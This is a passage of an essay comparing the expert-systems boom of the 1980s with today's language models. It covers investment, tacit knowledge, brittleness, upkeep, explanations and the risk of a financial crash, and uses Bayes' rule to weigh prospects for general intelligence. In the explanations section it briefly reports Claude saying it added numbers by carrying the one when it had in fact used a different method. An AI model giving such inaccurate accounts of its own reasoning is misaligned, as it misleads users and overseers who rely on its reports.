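| Research papers with the technology in the title | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 1 in 2022, 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
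| Papers on deployed applications with it in the title | 6 of 30 in 1989, 8 of 21 in 1991 | 4 of 9 in 2025, none earlier |
| Investment in one year | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the difference in scale. The early conferences were much smaller, American prices have roughly tripled since 1985, and the $252 billion covers corporate investment in every kind of AI. The present boom is still far larger. Software Memories, written by someone who worked with AI companies in the 1980s, says the expert systems business "never grew to be very large".

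Paper titles are also a poor guide to commercial health. At the applications conference, the word "expert" or "knowledge" appeared in up to 40% of titles in 1989 and up to 69% in 1993, by which time the market for the tools had crashed. Companies take years to put a technology into use and write about it, so a count of applications can keep rising after investors have left.

Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways:

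- Disillusionment: the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and researchers stop using its name. He puts expert systems here.
- Realism: the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for and use it as one part of larger systems.
- Explosion: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

Senator hopes for realism and considers it by far the most likely outcome, but he does not rule out an explosion. He wrote soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and the scientific results of 2026 make an explosion more plausible than it looked then. He says he is not trying to settle whether language models can reason or will become AGI, so people who cite the expert systems bust as proof that they can't do either are drawing a conclusion that he does not.

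Comparing the two periods in Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds that both had hype, needed the fastest computers, and used technology only loosely connected to human thought. But governments paid for most AI research in the twentieth century and academics did most of it, whereas investors and companies now dominate. Haigh adds that the older AI rarely left the laboratory, which is too harsh on expert systems, since businesses used hundreds of them.

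David Brock, a historian at the Computer History Museum, argues in *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018) that the experience of expert-systems researchers prefigured much of the current enthusiasm for machine learning. His essay grew out of a conference panel whose description, *AI History* (2017), quotes the magazine Computerworld as reporting that expert systems were "putting society at the brink of a massive application of artificial intelligence", which a magazine could also say about language models today.

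Brock thinks today's researchers could learn from how their predecessors dealt with the aims of making intelligence understandable and making programs that work. But Brock and Petrozzi (2020), in *CHM Releases New Recordings and Personal Stories with AI Expert Systems Pioneers*, call machine learning "very different" from the AI of the 1970s to 1990s.

### Gold bars and gold dust

In 2018 the Computer History Museum held a meeting of people who had built and sold expert systems, and later published the transcript (*AI*, 2020). Feigenbaum told the meeting that when his team went to a doctor for knowledge, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust". The gold bar was the doctor's whole judgement, packaged as rules. For a program on lung disease, the team wrote about 400 rules from roughly 215 cases. So few cases were enough because the doctor explained the reasoning behind each diagnosis.

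Machine learning gathers a little knowledge from each of many examples. Feigenbaum's example was a system that had learned to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Each photograph was labelled only with the name of the condition, so the system needed about 100,000 of them. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, said he had never seen enough labelled examples for this kind of learning in the 1980s, and Feigenbaum agreed. Writing rules was therefore a reasonable choice at the time.

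A major advantage of neural networks is that they can learn skills nobody can explain. Denny Brown, another participant, described how people learn to tell male chicks from female ones. The expert can't say what to look for, so the trainee guesses, hears "right" or "wrong", and improves without knowing how. A knowledge engineer couldn't get rules from interviewing such an expert, but a neural network can learn from the same guesses and corrections.

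The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge "tacit", and said that we can know more than we can tell. In "Polanyi's Revenge", a column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the idea to explain why AI developed in almost the opposite order to a child. Babies recognise faces and voices long before they can reason about anything difficult, whereas AI programs played chess and applied experts' rules long before they could recognise a face. This was because people could write down how to play chess and apply the rules, but not how to recognise a face. Recognition improved once the internet supplied enough labelled examples.

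Driving is a good test of the difference between expert systems and today's AI. According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Hubert Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars because nobody could set out the skill as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Dreyfus was right that the skill is hard to write down, but wrong that a computer needed explicit instructions to acquire it. Yet Feigenbaum reported in 2018 that the head of Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars, still had 600 people writing driving rules because he did not think learned vision was safe enough alone.

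### What learning from examples loses

The "revenge" in Kambhampati's title is that researchers came to prefer learning even where people already have explicit knowledge. He cites a paper on solving Rubik's Cube by learning from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He had also heard of companies that turned their written procedures into training data so that a system could learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's instructions and insists on working them out by watching colleagues.

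In his view, this means users can't follow the system's reasoning, be sure it has learned the right thing, or correct it by giving it a rule. One approved system for detecting skin cancer was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks on the skin next to harmless moles. The system had no way to use a rule as simple as "ignore the ink".

Language models have largely overcome the third problem. A company can now put its written procedures into a model's prompt, and the model will usually follow them. Expert systems were more consistent, because an inference engine applies a rule every time its conditions hold. Where people need that certainty, they can combine the two approaches. In mathematics, for example, a language model can write a proof, and a program that applies explicit logical rules can check every step.

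Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much stronger claim that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no readable rules can capture. The argument is a proof by contradiction. If people could write rules that described everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules can exist.

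The step about expert systems is mistaken because their history shows only that the rules people wrote after interviewing experts were weaker than a language model. Other rules, including ones researchers might extract from a trained network, might not be weaker. Nanda and colleagues extracted the exact method that a small network used for modular addition, and that method was the valuable part of what the network had learned. Most of what large models know is still unexplained, but this may be because the research is young.

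### Breadth and brittleness

MYCIN could use only 65 facts about a patient. A language model accepts any question that can be put into words, and has broad general knowledge to fall back on when its specialist knowledge runs out. Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis was that intelligent systems need this kind of general knowledge, though they expected people to enter it by hand.

Haigh doubted that breadth of this kind was real. In 2024 he tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning a car from 1/3 to 2/3. Haigh changed a word or two so that switching no longer helped. In one version, the host revealed the car. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six versions, and Haigh concluded that it was faking its reasoning.

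The test exposed a real weakness in the models of 2024, similar to an expert system applying a rule to a case it does not fit. But the test is now out of date, because the best models of late 2026 adapted published physics calculations to changed conditions, a far harder version of the same task. Weaker models given the physics task reused the old formulas.

Feigenbaum expected a different limit. He told the 2018 meeting that building a scientific theory or writing a novel was a purely symbolic task, which needed "deep thinking" rather than the recognition that neural networks were good at. Several other participants expected progress to come from combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Networks trained on text have since written long stories and found original proofs, so they can do some of the work that Feigenbaum considered purely symbolic. The other participants were partly right,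 as these models often use ordinary programs to calculate and to check their work.

Like expert systems, language models don't reliably detect the limits of their own knowledge. A language model's invented facts look like its true ones, just as MYCIN's dangerous advice about cholera looked like the rest of its advice. Expert systems were arguably safer in this respect, because each covered a field narrow enough for a user to learn where it ended, while a language model's weak spots are scattered across thousands of subjects.

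### Upkeep and computing power

Digital had to change about half of XCON's rules every year. A language model also goes out of date, but its developer can train a new version on newer data instead of finding and editing each changed fact, and users can supply recent information in the prompt. But correcting a single error is harder than in an expert system, where a knowledge engineer could find the faulty rule, because a network spreads each piece of knowledge over many weights.

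Retraining is also expensive. Haigh reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and that people in the industry expected later models to cost over $1 billion each. The team that maintained Digital's expert systems probably cost about $6 million a year, but it served one company, while a single training run produces a model that millions of people can use on almost any subject.

The two technologies also respond differently to faster computers. On a machine a million times as fast, MYCIN would give the same advice sooner. Its knowledge could grow only if people wrote more rules.

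IBM's speech recognition research, by contrast, shows how a method based on data can improve. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that IBM's researchers wanted a huge collection of English sentences to learn from, so they could find which words tend to follow others. They got most of it from 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, programs based on the same approach could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer.

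Many linguists and AI researchers had thought this impossible without deep knowledge. They liked to cite pairs such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", which a program seemingly could not parse without knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Fred Jelinek, who led the IBM group, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The same happened in translation. Feigenbaum said that all the computational linguists working in AI had failed to solve it, and that the solution came from enormous collections of bilingual text, such as Canada's official documents in English and French.

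The comparison is weakest when it comes to what limits progress. The main limit on an expert system was how fast people could write and correct rules, and money did little to raise it. The limits on machine learning are data, computing power and research ideas. Money can buy a great deal of computing power, and Smith estimated in 2018 that the amount available had already grown at least ten-thousandfold. Machine learning therefore does not face the obstacle that stopped expert systems, although past improvement does not guarantee that more computing power will be enough for general intelligence.

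### Explanations

Expert systems were clearly better than language models at explaining themselves. MYCIN displayed the rule it was actually using. A language model's explanation is more fluent, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, when it had in fact used a different method.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes the difference in terms of justification. People can be justified in believing something because they understand the reasons for it, or because it came from a reliable source. Hila argues that language models offer only the second kind of justification. They pass on information that someone else has already justified, and people who rely on them may gradually stop checking reasons for themselves.

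The worry about users is plausible, and it applies much less to expert systems, whose users could inspect the rules. But the models no longer only pass on what others have established. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had done before. Users of that result can rely on a proof checker, though they still may not understand why the hypothesis is true.

MYCIN could not give the medical reasons for its rules. The human experts in Brown's story could explain nothing about how they sorted chicks, yet farmers paid for their judgement because it was usually right. Poor explanations make a system harder to trust and correct, but they are weak evidence that it lacks intelligence.

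### Hardware and customers

Small companies made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. Senator points out that today's AI hardware comes from some of the richest companies in the world and works with their customers' other computing systems. Graphics chips were also already mass-produced for video games when AI researchers adopted them, so they had economies of scale that Lisp machines never achieved.

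A milder version of the Lisp machine story could still happen. If cheaper chips or models prove good enough for most work, companies that have built expensive data centres could lose a lot of money, as could their shareholders. But AI would become more widely available, much as better computers did when Sun's cheap workstations ruined Symbolics.

Senator explains that the main expense with an expert-system tool was filling it with knowledge. A language model already contains a large amount of knowledge, and an office worker can use it by typing an ordinary sentence. This helps explain how quickly companies adopted AI. Senator cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function.

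He also cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing. Both figures can be right, because a company counts as a user if one department has a chatbot, while a pilot project succeeds only if it changes how the company works. Expert systems had the same difficulty. Senator notes that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not have saved doctors much time. The two figures date from 2025 or earlier, when the models could do considerably less on their own.

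### Are investors spending too much?

A technology can change the world and still ruin many of its investors. Haigh writes that investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would be very important, but they bid share prices far too high. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By early 2025 it was not in the top 50, although its sales and profits were higher than at the peak. Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but investors financed too many of them, and J. P. Morgan made a fortune buying up struggling lines cheaply.

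Senator classes the internet as an explosion, which fairly describes the technology but not Cisco's share price. Anyone using his three endings to predict the future of AI therefore has to say whether the prediction is about the technology or the investments. An investment can also succeed without progress toward general intelligence, as XCON did when it saved Digital millions of dollars a year.

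Signs of financial strain had appeared by late 2026. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated that bond issues by the largest technology companies to pay for AI would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank said AI investment was supporting economic growth, but that borrowing on this scale made the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

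OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI was expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, and it reportedly had $130 billion in reserve, enough for almost three years at that rate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

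These figures are less precise than they look. An annualised figure is the revenue a company would receive in a year if the rate from a shorter period continued, so $50 billion could mean that OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion in one month. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

Flat revenue at one company also does not mean demand for AI has stopped growing. Some early testers disliked OpenAI's newest model, and competitors' models were more popular. OpenAI said its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that its rival Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By early December Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above the offering price. But a high share price is evidence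 of investors' confidence and not of future profits, since investors were equally enthusiastic about Cisco in 2000.

AI companies may well be spending too much, but none of these figures helps to decide whether machine learning can reach general intelligence. A crash could, however, slow research down. According to Wilson (2025) in *NLP Meets the World*, the computer scientist James Hendler blamed the 1980s AI winter on earlier cuts in government funding, cheaper hardware that upset the existing order, and AI researchers who "disowned" expert systems once the systems had succeeded in industry.

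Hendler thought the funding cuts took five to ten years to have their full effect, because projects that already had grants could carry on. Today's AI companies depend more on investors, who can withdraw their money much faster. A crash might therefore delay general intelligence by years if the method needs much more computing power. But it would not change whether the method can work. The internet, for example, kept growing after the crash of 2000.

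### Does a record of failure predict another failure?

Some sceptics argue from history alone. Researchers first expected logic and search to lead to general intelligence, then expected hand-written knowledge to do so, and both hopes failed. These sceptics conclude that machine learning, the latest hope, will probably fail too.

The argument has some force, because people excited about a method have often mistaken success at a few tasks for general ability. But there are very few cases, and the conclusion depends on how we count them. Expert systems and Cyc could be two failures or one, since both relied on rules that people wrote. Rosenblatt's perceptron could be a third failure, or an early version of the method that is now succeeding.

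Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much a short record can tell us. If we start with no idea how often attempts succeed, and then see s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no successes in three attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/5, or 20%, chance of success. With two attempts the chance is 25%, and with five it is about 14%. A few failures are therefore a reason for doubt, but they can't justify near certainty that the next attempt will fail. The rule also treats all the attempts as alike, which is questionable when their methods differ so much.

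The record of past attempts is also skewed by selection, because people stop looking for a route to general intelligence once they find one that works, so every attempt before the first success must be a failure. The same was true of powered aircraft in 1902. The Michie effect distorts the record too. Smith's *Engelmore Lecture* (2016) gives search engines as an example of AI that has "disappeared into the fabric" of ordinary software, and a list of what people still call failed AI leaves out such successes.

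Neural networks are the best counterexample to the idea that a technology's early failures predict its future. Haigh writes that computer scientists in the late 1970s regarded them as old and discredited, and textbooks of the 1980s left them out. By the mid-1990s students were learning about them as an exciting new idea, and in 1996 banks began using them to read handwritten amounts on cheques. The early failures had come from networks with one layer of weights and from a shortage of data and computing power, so they were a very poor guide to how neural networks would perform once researchers removed those obstacles.

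Past failures tell us more about today's AI when their causes are still present. Much of what went wrong with expert systems and Cyc is explained by the effort of writing rules by hand, which doesn't apply to a system that learns from data. But people still tend to mistake a narrow success for a general one. That is a good reason to test today's systems on many unfamiliar tasks, though it doesn't justify ignoring the results.

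We can use Bayes' rule to combine the historical record with those results. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that, based on history, we put the chance that machine learning can reach general intelligence at 20%. Suppose we then see strong performance across many unfamiliar tasks, which was 80% likely if machine learning can reach general intelligence and 20% likely if it can't. This evidence is therefore four times as likely if it can.

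Imagine 100 methods with the same starting chance. Twenty can reach general intelligence, and 16 of those produce the strong performance. Eighty cannot, but 16 of those produce it too. So of the 32 methods that perform strongly, half can reach general intelligence:

(0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16/0.32 = 50%

Other starting points and other strengths of evidence give different answers.

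| Starting chance | Evidence twice as likely if general | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Much of the disagreement about AGI is about which column of the table to use. High scores on public exams belong near the left, or even further left, because a narrow system could get them by training on similar questions. Success on unpublished problems in many fields belongs further to the right. Someone who believes that a fitted function could do equally well on any test without being intelligent would consider the evidence equally likely either way, and would stay at the starting chance whatever the systems did.

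It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent results, each four times as likely if the method is general as if it is not, would together raise the probability that it is general from 20% to 80%. But physics and mathematics depend on many of the same skills, so a model that does well in one will probably do well in the other, and the second result adds less evidence than the first. A test of something quite different, such as learning a new job over several months, would add more.
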